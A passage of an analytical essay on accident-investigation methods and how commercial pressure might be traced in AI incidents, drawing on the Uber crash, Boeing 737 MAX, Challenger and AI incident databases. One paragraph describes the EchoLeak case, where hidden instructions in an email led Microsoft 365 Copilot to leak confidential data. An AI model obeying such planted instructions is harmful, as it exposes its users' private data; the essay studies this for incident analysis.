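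If the analyst also knows how often each part fails, they can use the tree to calculate a probability. Suppose the software misses one such pedestrian in 100, and the operator misses one in 100. With Volvo's braking off, both would miss one pedestrian in 10,000, but only if their failures are independent. The NTSB cites research showing that people monitor an automated system less well when it rarely fails. If the operator has stopped paying attention and misses half the pedestrians, both would miss one in 200.

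Fault trees mostly cover failures by parts and operators. An analyst can add a box for a company decision, such as Uber's removal of the second operator, but the method has no step for finding such decisions.

The psychologist James Reason proposed a model that traces causes further up the organisation. He compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. An accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are mistakes by people close to the accident, while others are conditions that managers or designers created long before.

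The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, or HFACS, turns Reason's model into a coding scheme with four levels. Here is how an analyst might code the crash:

- **Unsafe acts:** the operator watched her phone.
- **Preconditions for unsafe acts:** she had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode and had probably become complacent.
- **Unsafe supervision:** supervisors had a camera pointing at her but rarely reviewed the video.
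- **Organisational influences:** Uber's self-driving division had no formal safety plan.

Researchers use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) to code the findings of accident investigations, and can then count the codes across hundreds of accidents. Its four standard levels extend to the top of the company but exclude regulators. The organisational level covers time pressure, production quotas and incentives, so an analyst could code commercial pressure, but only if the original investigators had looked for it.

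### The crash as an AcciMap

AcciMap, which the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen developed, examines causes at higher levels of the system. The analyst gathers events, decisions and conditions from reports and interviews, then maps the whole accident in a single diagram, placing each item on a level from equipment to government and drawing arrows to show which ones influenced others. Stanton and Salmon applied the method to the Uber crash in *Actor Map and AcciMap* to look beyond the driver and the pedestrian. *Models and methods for collision analysis* used the same crash to compare eight methods, as part of a project to develop a road collision investigation branch in the UK.

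The NTSB did not publish its findings as an AcciMap, but they fit the levels well:

| Level | What the NTSB found |
|---|---|
| Government and regulators | Federal safety self-assessments were voluntary. Arizona required no application to test a self-driving car with a person inside. |
| Company management | The division had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations, who lacked experience in safety management, did that job as well. |
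| Technical and operational management | Uber disabled Volvo's emergency braking during tests, made its own software hold off braking for a second, and cut the operators in each car from two to one. Supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. |
| People and events that night | The operator watched her phone. The pedestrian crossed in front of the car. The software kept reclassifying her. |
| Equipment and surroundings | The software lost an object's history when it reclassified it, and gave no alert when it began to hold off braking. The street was lit, and the car was travelling at about 45 mph. |

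The detection fault is near the bottom of the map, but several decisions two levels up determined how much harm it could do. Uber had disabled Volvo's automatic braking and removed the second operator, leaving one person as the main protection against a fault the company should have expected. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and it trained operators to watch for jaywalkers even though its software was not ready for them.

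The arrows between the boxes need evidence too. The NTSB concluded that the poor safety culture helped create the conditions for the operator's distraction, which supports an arrow between the two. An arrow from the missing safety plan to the removal of the second operator is only a plausible guess, because a company with a plan might have made the same decision.

### What CAST would ask

Leveson's Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) treats an accident as a failure of control rather than a chain of broken parts. A controller can be software, a driver, a manager or a regulator. Each controller gives instructions to whatever is below it, receives information back, and acts on its picture of the situation. If that picture is wrong, an accident can happen even when no part has broken.

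CAST is the procedure for investigating an accident with this model. The analyst identifies the hazard and the safety rule that should have prevented it, then draws the control structure, including who reports to whom. For each controller, the analyst asks what it was responsible for, what it did, what information it had, and why its action seemed reasonable at the time. Finally, the analyst examines how the controllers coordinated and how the whole structure changed before the accident. CAST produces an explanation of each controller's actions and a list of recommended changes to the structure, and the analysis can include controllers as high up as the legislature.

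In Tempe, the operator was supposed to take over in an emergency, but the software didn't alert her when it was delaying braking. Supervisors were supposed to enforce the phone ban. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken it, then retrained nine and fired nine. The company had good reason to think phones were a problem, but its checks remained infrequent and usually followed a report about an operator. An analyst using CAST would ask what the managers believed those checks were achieving.

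An analyst using it would also ask why Uber went from two operators to one about five months before the crash. This is the closest any of the four methods comes to addressing motive.

### The motive that the inquiry did not test

Uber told the NTSB that using one operator per car instead of two let it run more test vehicles, and that a new tablet had made the second operator's note-taking simple enough for one person. The NTSB recorded this explanation but concentrated its analysis on the effects of the change, which had removed a layer of safety and given the remaining operator more to do.

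Uber may have wanted more cars on the road because it was racing a rival, or just because its engineers wanted more data. In a separate statement, the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, suggested instead that Uber had dropped the second person because testing was going so well, and called this another case of automation complacency. To choose between these explanations, an investigator would need records from autumn 2017, such as targets for test miles, staffing budgets and any objections from safety staff. Investigators of some other accidents did establish production pressure, but those in this case did not set out to test for it.

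The decision about Volvo's braking has the same problem. Uber and Volvo said that the two systems' radars might interfere, and that the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. After the crash, their engineers solved both problems, and Uber resumed testing nine months later with Volvo's braking active. Uber may have been able to do this earlier and not wanted the delay. But even without a deadline, the fix could have looked like a low priority until a death made it urgent.

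The NTSB could make useful recommendations without settling whether Uber was reckless or naive. It recommended that Uber finish setting up a safety management system and that Arizona require companies to apply before testing. But if schedule pressure did drive the change to one operator, a new safety department would help only if it had the authority to slow testing down.

### Whether analysts agree

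A method for finding causes isn't much use if two competent people get different answers from it. Researchers have tested how well analysts agree when they use HFACS, whose codes are easy to compare. In *Pilot Error and Its Relationship with Higher Organizational Levels* (Li and Harris, 2006), two analysts coded the same 523 accidents in Taiwan's air force and agreed in about 72% to 96% of cases, depending on the category.

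Those percentages are flattering, because analysts often agree by chance when a cause is rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two analysts read the same 100 incident reports and each finds schedule pressure in ten. If each had picked ten reports at random, they would still agree on about 82 of the 100, mostly because both would say "no". If they actually agree on 90, they have only five of their ten picks in common. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, is then (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44. Li and Harris's kappas ranged from 0.44 to 0.83.

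Other results are worse. Olsen and Shorrock (2010), in *Evaluation of the HFACS-ADF Safety Classification System*, tested an Australian military version of the scheme in an air traffic control unit. Analysts had low agreement with each other and with their own earlier coding.

Coding a written report is also easier than investigating an incident, because someone else has already decided which facts to include. Analysts using AcciMap or CAST must choose the boxes, arrows and system boundaries themselves, so I expect them to agree even less. When one group's diagram of an AI incident puts commercial pressure at the top, it would be worth having a second group draw its own diagram before seeing the first.

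### Where to stop

Every cause has its own causes, so an investigation has to stop somewhere. A stop rule is whatever determines where it stops. Rasmussen described three common reasons for stopping: the information runs out, the investigator reaches a familiar kind of failure that seems like a sufficient explanation, or the investigator finds something people know how to fix.

Suppose the chatbot in the ibuprofen case gave bad advice because its training rewarded reassuring answers. Suppose also that nobody noticed because a manager had cut the medical test when the launch date moved up, and that the company moved the date because a competitor was about to launch. An engineer might stop tracing the causes at the training, which she can change. The company might stop at the missing test, which it can promise to add. An outside analyst may have to stop there too, because the launch schedule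 is secret. A critic of the industry might go straight to competition, a familiar explanation that can be offered without seeing the schedule.

Investigators who agree about the facts might each stop at a different cause and call it the root cause. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* call this mistake "root cause seduction". Investigators usually stop at an operator's error or a technical failure and ignore management. The organisation then fixes the symptom and has the same accident again.

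An analyst can also trace causes back too far. Competition alone doesn't explain why a particular launch went wrong, because nearly every AI company has rivals. A sensible rule is to stop when the next cause back would apply equally to launches that went well, or when the evidence runs out, and to record which of these happened. Otherwise, "we found no evidence of commercial pressure" in a short summary could mean either that the calendar showed the date didn't matter or that the analyst never saw the calendar.

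In the Uber case, the NTSB traced the chain of causes fairly far up, but it stopped at "inadequate safety culture", a familiar kind of failure that people have some idea how to fix. That finding doesn't explain why a division with over 1,000 employees had nobody whose main job was safety.

### A framework for AI agents

The four methods came from industries with physical machinery, and none has categories for a training process or a prompt. Ezell and colleagues fill that gap with a framework made for AI agents. It sorts causes into three groups:

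- **System factors** come from how the developer built the agent. They include training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer gives the model) and scaffolding, the code that connects the model to its tools.
- **Contextual factors** come from the particular task. The instructions may be vague, a tool may be unavailable, or a web page may contain false or malicious text.
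- **Cognitive errors** are visible flaws in what the agent did. It may have overlooked something, misunderstood it, chosen badly or carried out a good plan incorrectly. The label does not assume that the agent thinks like a person.

System and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which lead to the incident. These categories can overlap, and Ezell and colleagues advise analysts to use whichever one best helps them identify a remedy.

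They apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found and Microsoft then fixed. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. The scaffolding's failure to filter the email was a system factor, and the malicious text in the inbox was a contextual factor. The cognitive error is less clear, because Copilot may have mistaken the instructions for the user's, or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Investigators would need Copilot's logs and reasoning traces to find out which happened.

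The framework from Ezell and colleagues is more useful than HFACS for working out what failed inside an agent, but it barely covers commercial decisions. It is modelled partly on HFACS and describes a chain of causes that begins with organisational practices. Yet its detailed list of factors begins with training data and has no entry for a shortened test, an overruled warning or a launch brought forward. The records it asks companies to keep are also mostly technical.

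Commercial decisions can still appear in the framework through their technical effects. For example, the framework lists feedback that teaches a model to maximise users' approval, but not a company's reason for wanting that approval. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The framework correctly classifies this as a system prompt problem, but doesn't cover who ordered the change or why nobody stopped it.

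The ibuprofen case shows the same limit. An investigator using the framework would find that training feedback was the system factor and that the chatbot misunderstood the risk, whether the testers never thought of drug combinations, a manager cut the medical test, or an executive ignored its results. Ezell and colleagues say their list is not exhaustive, so an investigator could add the upper levels of an AcciMap to it. The cut test would then have its own box, and the investigator would have to find out who cut it and why.

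## Past inquiries and statistical studies that tested for commercial pressure

Investigators of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the Challenger disaster looked for commercial pressure and had access to contracts, internal messages or testimony. The NTSB did not test whether such pressure led Uber to remove its second operator.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in October 2018, and another flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both times a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that Boeing had added because the plane's larger engines changed how it handled. MCAS kept pushing the nose down until the pilots lost control. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

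The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) draws on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. Democratic staff wrote it, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Outsiders can check some of the evidence because Boeing published roughly 150 pages of messages after what Aviation Week's *House Lawmakers Assail Boeing Following Latest Email Dump* describes as intense pressure from Congress.

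The committee's case centres on pilot training. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous model, the 737 NG, to switch to the MAX without simulator training, because that training would have cost airlines money and delayed the plane's entry into service. In a December 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing agreed to pay $1 million per plane if Southwest's pilots could not fly both models interchangeably, and to cover extra training costs if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required a simulator. The committee estimated that Boeing could have owed nearly $400 million, a figure that seems to include 115 planes that Southwest only had an option to buy.

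That contract is excellent evidence of an incentive, but the two managers who ran the MAX programme said they were largely unaware of it. If so, the contract can't have influenced them directly. They still knew about the goal, which one of them, chief project engineer Michael Teal, called "a design objective".

Two emails from 2013 connect the goal to MCAS. In May, Teal sent senior staff a list of risks to the training goal, including an autopilot change that MCAS required. In June, an employee summarised a meeting about MCAS and warned that emphasising it as a new function might mean "greater certification and training impact". Seven years later, Teal told the committee that he did not recall MCAS ever being a training concern. Anyone relying only on his interview would probably have missed the connection.

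The most quoted messages came from the 737's chief technical pilot. In December 2014 he wrote that if Boeing lost its training goal, the blame would fall "squarely on my shoulders". In March 2017 he wrote that Boeing "will not allow" a simulator requirement, and that December he boasted of saving the company "a sick amount of $$$$". (A jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.) The 2017 messages are the most colourful, but he wrote them around or after the time the FAA certified the plane, so they can't explain its design. They are much better evidence about why airlines did not train their pilots in simulators. In June 2017 he complained that Lion Air might want a simulator, and that month he was trying to talk an airline out of one.

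Boeing's managers had an innocent explanation. A pilot might fly an NG to Kansas City and then a MAX to Detroit, so it is safer if the two planes handle alike. That is a good reason to make them similar, but it doesn't justify avoiding emphasis on MCAS being new. Boeing also pointed out that it had repeatedly told regulators about MCAS by name and called it new, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accepts that Boeing did not hide it from them. But the FAA group that set training requirements learned only after the Lion Air crash that Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful in March 2016.

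All three explanations apply here. Relying on one sensor was a technical error. There was also an evaluation gap. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic", but Boeing never told the FAA, and it didn't repeat several tests after redesigning MCAS in 2016.

The but-for test is harder to apply to commercial pressure. A simulator session might not have prevented the crashes, because Boeing had asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and a session on normal procedures would not have covered it. The better argument is that without the goal of avoiding simulator training, Boeing would have described MCAS more fully, and regulators would then have looked harder and objected to its reliance on a single sensor. Each step is plausible, but the emails directly support only the first.

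Other evidence showed pressure without linking it to the crashes. In a November 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure. The survey did not ask about MCAS, and the committee gives no figure from another programme for comparison. In June 2018 a manager at the factory warned that exhausted workers were rushing to finish planes, and said he was hesitant to put his family on one. Boeing kept increasing production. The committee found no evidence that the factory problems he described contributed to either crash.

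### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its seven crew. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended against launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F.

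The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* uses testimony to reconstruct the conference call held the evening before the launch. George Hardy of NASA said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation against launching. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, asked, in effect, whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then muted the line and talked for about half an hour. One of them told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. They returned to the call and recommended launching. The commission concluded that they had reversed themselves "to accommodate a major customer".

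Most of these remarks can be explained without commercial pressure, though they sound like clear evidence of it. Hardy also said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy testified that he was objecting to a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. Jerry Mason, the senior Thiokol manager in the room, said NASA's remarks made little difference to him. Lund recalled feeling that he had to prove the booster would fail, when normally he had to prove it was ready. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who argued against launching, thought his managers were under a lot of pressure, but he inferred this from the tone of the call. These are all recollections from after the disaster, by people who had reasons to defend themselves.

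The sociologist Diane Vaughan went back to the same archive for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), expecting to find that managers had broken rules to meet a schedule. Instead she found what she called the normalisation of deviance, in which a group gradually accepts a warning sign as normal because nothing terrible has followed it. Engineers found unexpected damage to the O-rings, analysed it, and decided there was enough margin to fly. The next flight came back safely, which seemed to confirm the analysis. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted.

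The launch waivers show how the two accounts differ. After serious O-ring damage in 1985, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches, and Mulloy then waived it for six flights in a row. Vaughan found that a waiver was itself an official procedure, with its own analysis and signatures, although it can look like a manager ignoring a safety rule. In her account, production pressure still mattered as a background assumption about how NASA worked, but nobody weighed lives against the schedule that evening.

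The Rogers Commission also wrote that NASA and Thiokol ended up treating the joint as "an acceptable flight risk", so the two accounts differ mainly over what the managers understood. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall Space Flight Center, says the commission held that managers knew or should have known the joints were hazardous, and that this interpretation has dominated discussion since.

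Here is the evidence that would help decide between them:

| Evidence | If managers knowingly took a risk to protect the schedule | If they had come to see the risk as normal |
|---|---|---|
| Private notes from before the launch | They admit a danger that the official papers leave out | They match the official papers |
| Earlier flights | Standards loosen when the schedule tightens | Standards loosen after each safe flight, whatever the schedule |
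| Rules | Managers skip or falsify required steps | Managers follow the steps, including formal waivers |
| Other hazards | Managers push past those too | Managers delay when a hazard exceeds a recognised limit |

The last two rows mostly support Vaughan's explanation. NASA had called off the launch the day before because of crosswinds, so its managers were willing to delay for a hazard they recognised. Mulloy said the cold broke no written launch rule. That night a senior manager did accept bad weather in the area where ships would recover the boosters, but the weather limit was only advisory, and Mulloy's concern was losing parachutes and other equipment.

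The evidence on the first row is mixed. Thiokol's engineers had been documenting their growing concern for months, so not everyone saw the risk as normal, but even Boisjoly had been comfortable flying at ordinary temperatures. The second row would probably be the most informative, but NASA was short of money and time for most of the shuttle's history, so there are few launches without that pressure to compare with the rest.

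Even if Vaughan is right, schedule pressure could have been a but-for cause of the Challenger launch. The engineers were only asking NASA to wait for warmer weather. With a looser schedule, managers who sincerely thought the risk was acceptable might still have agreed to wait, because a delay would have caused them few problems.

The same thing could happen with the chatbot in the ibuprofen case. Suppose each version gets a few drug questions wrong, nobody reports any harm, and the testers raise the acceptable error rate a little before every launch. The fatal version would have passed its test. No manager would have cut any tests, and the records of that launch would look fine. To notice the change, an investigator would have to compare the acceptable error rates over several launches, then check whether they rose faster before tight deadlines.

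### Two statistical studies

Statistical studies compare many decisions made under commercial pressure with many made without it, and check which turned out worse. This method doesn't require knowing what the decision-makers were thinking.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) studied the deadlines that a 1992 law created for the FDA's reviews of new drugs. Approvals began to bunch up in the weeks before a deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, drugs approved in the last two months before their deadlines had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

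The estimate of 5.5 is very uncertain because withdrawals are rare, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff members Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple replied that the data contained errors and that the result did not hold up after they corrected them. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter and other colleagues, again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before deadlines. I think the link is probably real, but the 5.5 is unreliable.

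Selection may also explain some of the difference, because easy reviews finish early and the drugs still under review near a deadline may be the doubtful ones. Those drugs would cause more problems even if the FDA never hurried. Comparing drugs approved just before their deadlines with drugs approved just after reduces this concern, since both groups had long reviews. The study is evidence about deadlines more than about profit, because the pressure acted on a regulator.

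*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) used injury records that American workplaces had reported to the federal safety agency to compare firms that met or barely beat analysts' earnings forecasts with firms that missed or comfortably beat them. A firm that barely makes its target is more likely to have strained to reach it. Injury rates were roughly 5% to 15% higher in the firms that met or barely beat forecasts. Those firms also had heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which suggests how the pressure may have affected workers' safety.

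The firms that comfortably beat their forecasts did not have high injury rates. They should have if busy years, rather than pressure to meet forecasts, were raising both earnings and injuries.

Neither study can settle a single case. Suppose pressure really does raise injuries by 15%, so that 115 people are hurt where 100 would have been anyway. Then pressure accounts for 15 of the 115 injuries, or about 13%, and nothing in the data shows which 15. The general formula, if pressure only ever adds injuries, is:

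share due to pressure = (risk ratio − 1) / risk ratio

For the drug withdrawals, a ratio of 5.5 gives 82%, but the confidence interval runs from 23% to 96%. Even a precise figure would be an average over drugs whose reviews went very differently. Investigators could use it as a starting probability, as in the Bayesian calculation for the chatbot, and revise it as they found memos and calendars.

A researcher could try the same design on AI launches, but there are too few of them to give a reliable result. Suppose the researcher classifies 20 of 40 major launches as rushed, and finds serious incidents after six of the rushed launches and three of the others. The rushed launches have twice the incident rate, but a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 45% of the time. The researcher would also have to classify the launches without knowing which ones went wrong, because hindsight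 would bias the classification.

### What outsiders can compile about AI companies

Public records can show where pressure was likely and which launches deserve a closer look, though they can't replace internal emails. They are most useful when they cover every launch by a company, including those that went well, because an analyst who starts from an incident will nearly always find something suspicious around it.

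Release dates are the easiest evidence of commercial pressure to collect. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025, 29 days after GPT-5.1 and about three weeks after Google released Gemini 3. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just declared a "code red" over competition with ChatGPT. The timing is consistent with a rushed response to Google, but it isn't enough to show that OpenAI rushed. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the code red had helped with the release but was not why it came that week. Large models also take months to build, so much of the work must have been done before Gemini 3 came out.

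Launches also coincide by chance. On February 5, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. If a company's rivals release 18 models a year on random dates, a given day has about a 50% chance of falling within a week of a rival's release. Plaintiffs suing OpenAI allege that it shortened GPT-4o's safety testing to launch ahead of Google, a claim that launch dates alone could never prove.

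The time allowed for outside testing is closer to what an investigator wants to know. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini before their release in April 2025, and described its testing period as relatively short. A short period could mean that the company was impatient, or that it had only just finished the model. The length of the period also doesn't show how many people were testing or whether the company would have acted on bad news. The evidence of commercial pressure would be stronger if the same company had given the same testers longer with a comparable model when no rival was about to launch.

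Companies sometimes weaken a safety commitment shortly before a launch. On April 15, 2025, OpenAI published a new version of its *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, which allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI released o3 the next day. The new clause probably made no difference to that launch, although the timing looks bad, because OpenAI had judged that o3 fell below the framework's "High" risk threshold. The old framework was also more than a year old and due for revision.

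Anthropic's change a month later did affect a launch. On May 14, 2025, it narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer required protection against theft by employees with access to the systems that handle a model's weights, the numerical settings that training produces. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. Perhaps Anthropic could not meet the old version in time. Its engineers may instead have learned while implementing it that the old wording required something impractical at that level, and Anthropic did say it was applying the standard to Opus 4 as a precaution. Either way, the change could help explain an incident only if an employee stole the weights, not if the model gave bad medical advice.

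Staffing changes are easy to misread. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team, a small group that mainly explained the company's mission to employees and the public. An analyst who knew only the team's name could read this as a cut to safety research. OpenAI called the change a routine reorganisation and gave the team's members other roles. An analyst would learn more from the number of people testing models before each launch, but companies rarely publish it. Job advertisements and professional profiles give only a rough idea of that number, because people change titles and teams without changing what they do.

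Investor filings can reveal the same kind of incentive as the Southwest contract. In spring 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank announced that it would invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. The possible $20 billion reduction was far more than Boeing stood to lose to Southwest, and the terms were public at the time. However, the condition concerned OpenAI's corporate structure, not the release of any particular model, and an investor might reasonably want ordinary shares in a conventional company. To connect the condition to an AI incident, an investigator would need evidence like Boeing's 2013 emails, in which employees discussed how a commercial goal affected a specific technical decision.

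## What incident databases and mandatory reports can show

Internal emails like Boeing's rarely become public, so researchers often look for patterns across many incidents instead. Four public projects collect or classify AI incidents, mostly from news stories. They can help an analyst check whether something similar has happened before, but they contain very little about why a company launched a product when it did.

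### Where the cases come from

Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or other public document to the AI Incident Database (AIID). Editors then attach it to an existing incident or open a new one. Incident numbers had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026). The AIAAIC Repository, which covers AI, algorithms and automation, also takes submissions from the public. It began in 2019 as a private project about reputational risk, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*.

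The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, compiles its database almost automatically. A service processes over 150,000 news articles a day, and language models pick out the events in which AI caused harm or plausibly could, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. In November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,900 entries.

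The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes how the MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID) by risk, cause and severity. Because the tracker doesn't collect its own cases, finding the same pattern in both sources isn't independent confirmation.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged the three databases that do collect cases. Removing hazards and duplicates left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026, with 2,872 from the AIID and AIAAIC and 6,129 from the OECD monitor.

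The databases also define incidents differently. The AIID includes alleged harms and near misses. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. This is a but-for test of the AI system's role, not of anyone's decision to release it. The OECD requires actual harm for an "incident" and calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard". AIAAIC's definition also covers potential harm, as Sidhu and colleagues note, but only if the event becomes public.

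If the man in the ibuprofen case had thrown the pills away, the AIID could have listed that as a near miss and the OECD as a hazard. But it probably wouldn't have reached any of the databases.

The OECD's automated labels can be very broad. In November 2026 its monitor classified 850 job cuts at Qantas as an AI incident because the airline was outsourcing work and adopting AI. It classified Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts as a hazard. The monitor's total includes these cases along with chatbots that gave dangerous advice.

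### Coding a real incident

That month the OECD monitor also listed an incident involving Claude, Anthropic's AI model. A law professor, William Baude, had given Claude a routine editing task, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. The files were recoverable.

Two taxonomies can classify the cause. Pittaras and McGregor published Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) in 2023. A coder records what the system was for, what technology it used and what technical failure occurred, and marks each label as "known" or "potential". MIT's causal taxonomy records which entity caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. Here is how an analyst might code the deletion, with plain descriptions in place of GMF's official labels:

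| Taxonomy | Field | Code |
|---|---|---|
| GMF | Goal | Editing documents (known) |
| GMF | Method | Large language model (known) |
| GMF | Technical failure | Misunderstood the request, or used the wrong file command (potential) |
| MIT | Entity | AI |
| MIT | Intent | Unintentional |
| MIT | Timing | Post-deployment |

The word "potential" is useful because it keeps readers from mistaking a guess for a finding. The analyst would need the transcript or a credible technical account from Anthropic to change "potential" to "known".

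Neither taxonomy has a field for who decided how much access Claude should have to users' files, whether anyone had tested it for accidental deletion, or whether a deadline affected either choice. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* gives GMF's fields as the goal, the technology and the technical failure, although it describes GMF as covering "technological and process factors".

MIT's "Intent" and "Timing" fields reveal less about company incentives than their names suggest. "Intent" records whether the harm was intended, so an incident would still be coded "unintentional" if the company had cut a safety test to meet a deadline. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that only 2% of incidents have the pre-deployment code, so "Timing" probably rarely captures a test that someone skipped before launch. In the ibuprofen case, the codes would be the same whether or not a manager had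 cut the medical test.

The AIID's editors leave out motives partly because Atherton and McGregor tell them not to include speculative motives, or technical claims that the sources do not establish. That rule is sensible for an archive of allegations, but it means that a researcher who finds little about commercial pressure in the AIID can't conclude that such pressure is rare.

Better labelling won't correct errors in the incident reports themselves. In MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two human reviewers and eight language models classified the same ten incidents. On the causal taxonomy, every model agreed with the reviewers' final answers more often than the reviewers had at first agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but ten incidents is a tiny sample. The reviewers could also use only the reports in the AI Incident Database, so the study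 tested whether a model reads a news story the way an expert does. If a story had the cause wrong, the reviewers and models could all agree on the wrong cause.

### What studies across incidents have found

In 2024, Simon Mylius tried to get further into causes by using language models to build fault trees from incident reports. Sidhu and colleagues call the results "candidate causes", and the method can't provide much more than that. A model given one article about the ibuprofen case could reasonably list "inadequate testing before release". It could list the same cause for almost any AI incident, so its output barely changes how likely it is that inadequate testing caused this one. The results are more useful as a list of things to investigate.

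*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) builds a taxonomy from 202 incidents, with fields for causes, responsible entities and who disclosed the incident. A field for organisational causes would improve on GMF, but a coder can fill it in only if somebody has revealed what happened inside the organisation.

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) used the AIID's records to study public responses to AI harms. They found that having an identifiable responsible party does not necessarily lead to more accountability, and that responses depend heavily on context, including who built the system and who was harmed. Whether a company apologizes or withdraws a product is therefore poor evidence of what caused an incident.

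Allmendinger and colleagues examined whether companies had warned investors before AI incidents occurred. American securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and those companies can be liable for misleading statements. The researchers used language models to sort incidents and company filings into 24 types of risk. They then checked 1,901 incidents for which they had filings from before and after.

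In about 45% of these cases, the company had disclosed that type of risk before the incident. In 50%, it disclosed the risk neither before nor after. Filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the information ecosystem. Companies reported fewer than 2% of incidents.

An earlier warning to investors is often weak evidence that a company knew about a specific danger and launched anyway, because almost half of the valid matches depended on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. If the chatbot company had told investors that its AI might produce inaccurate answers, that would hardly show that anyone there knew about the danger involving ibuprofen and warfarin. The lack of a warning is also weak evidence that a company didn't know, because a danger to users may not seem important to investors.

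### Why raw counts mislead

Paeth, Atherton and colleagues counted just over 750 incidents in the AIID in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). Two years later there were more than twice as many. This does not show that AI became twice as dangerous. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes three things:

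recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

Suppose people use chatbots twice as much, each use becomes half as likely to cause harm, and journalists become three times as likely to report the harms that occur. The number of recorded incidents triples even though chatbots have become safer to use.

The share of AI incidents that databases record depends mainly on the press. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) notes that the AIID, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD monitor all consist of incidents reported in the news media. Atherton told TIME that global reporting is "a fraction of the lived realities of everybody experiencing AI harms". Mengesha and colleagues note that news stories favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow or widely spread harms. The press might report that a man was hospitalised after taking a chatbot's advice, but it probably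 would not report a thousand cases of mild stomach bleeding caused by such advice.

The editors' interests also affect which incidents are recorded. At least 15 of the 148 incidents that the AIID added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated election videos there and searched back through the local press. That preserved cases that international media had missed, but the count can't show whether Kosovo has more AI incidents than its neighbours.

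Dividing incidents by uses would give a rate, but companies rarely publish the number of uses. If one chatbot has 12 recorded incidents and 600 million users, and another has 4 incidents and 100 million users, the second has fewer incidents but twice as many per user. Atherton and McGregor warn against using AIID counts as safety rates without a defensible denominator. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a similar collection for AI agents, also rules out using its data to rank vendors or to make causal claims about autonomy or controls.

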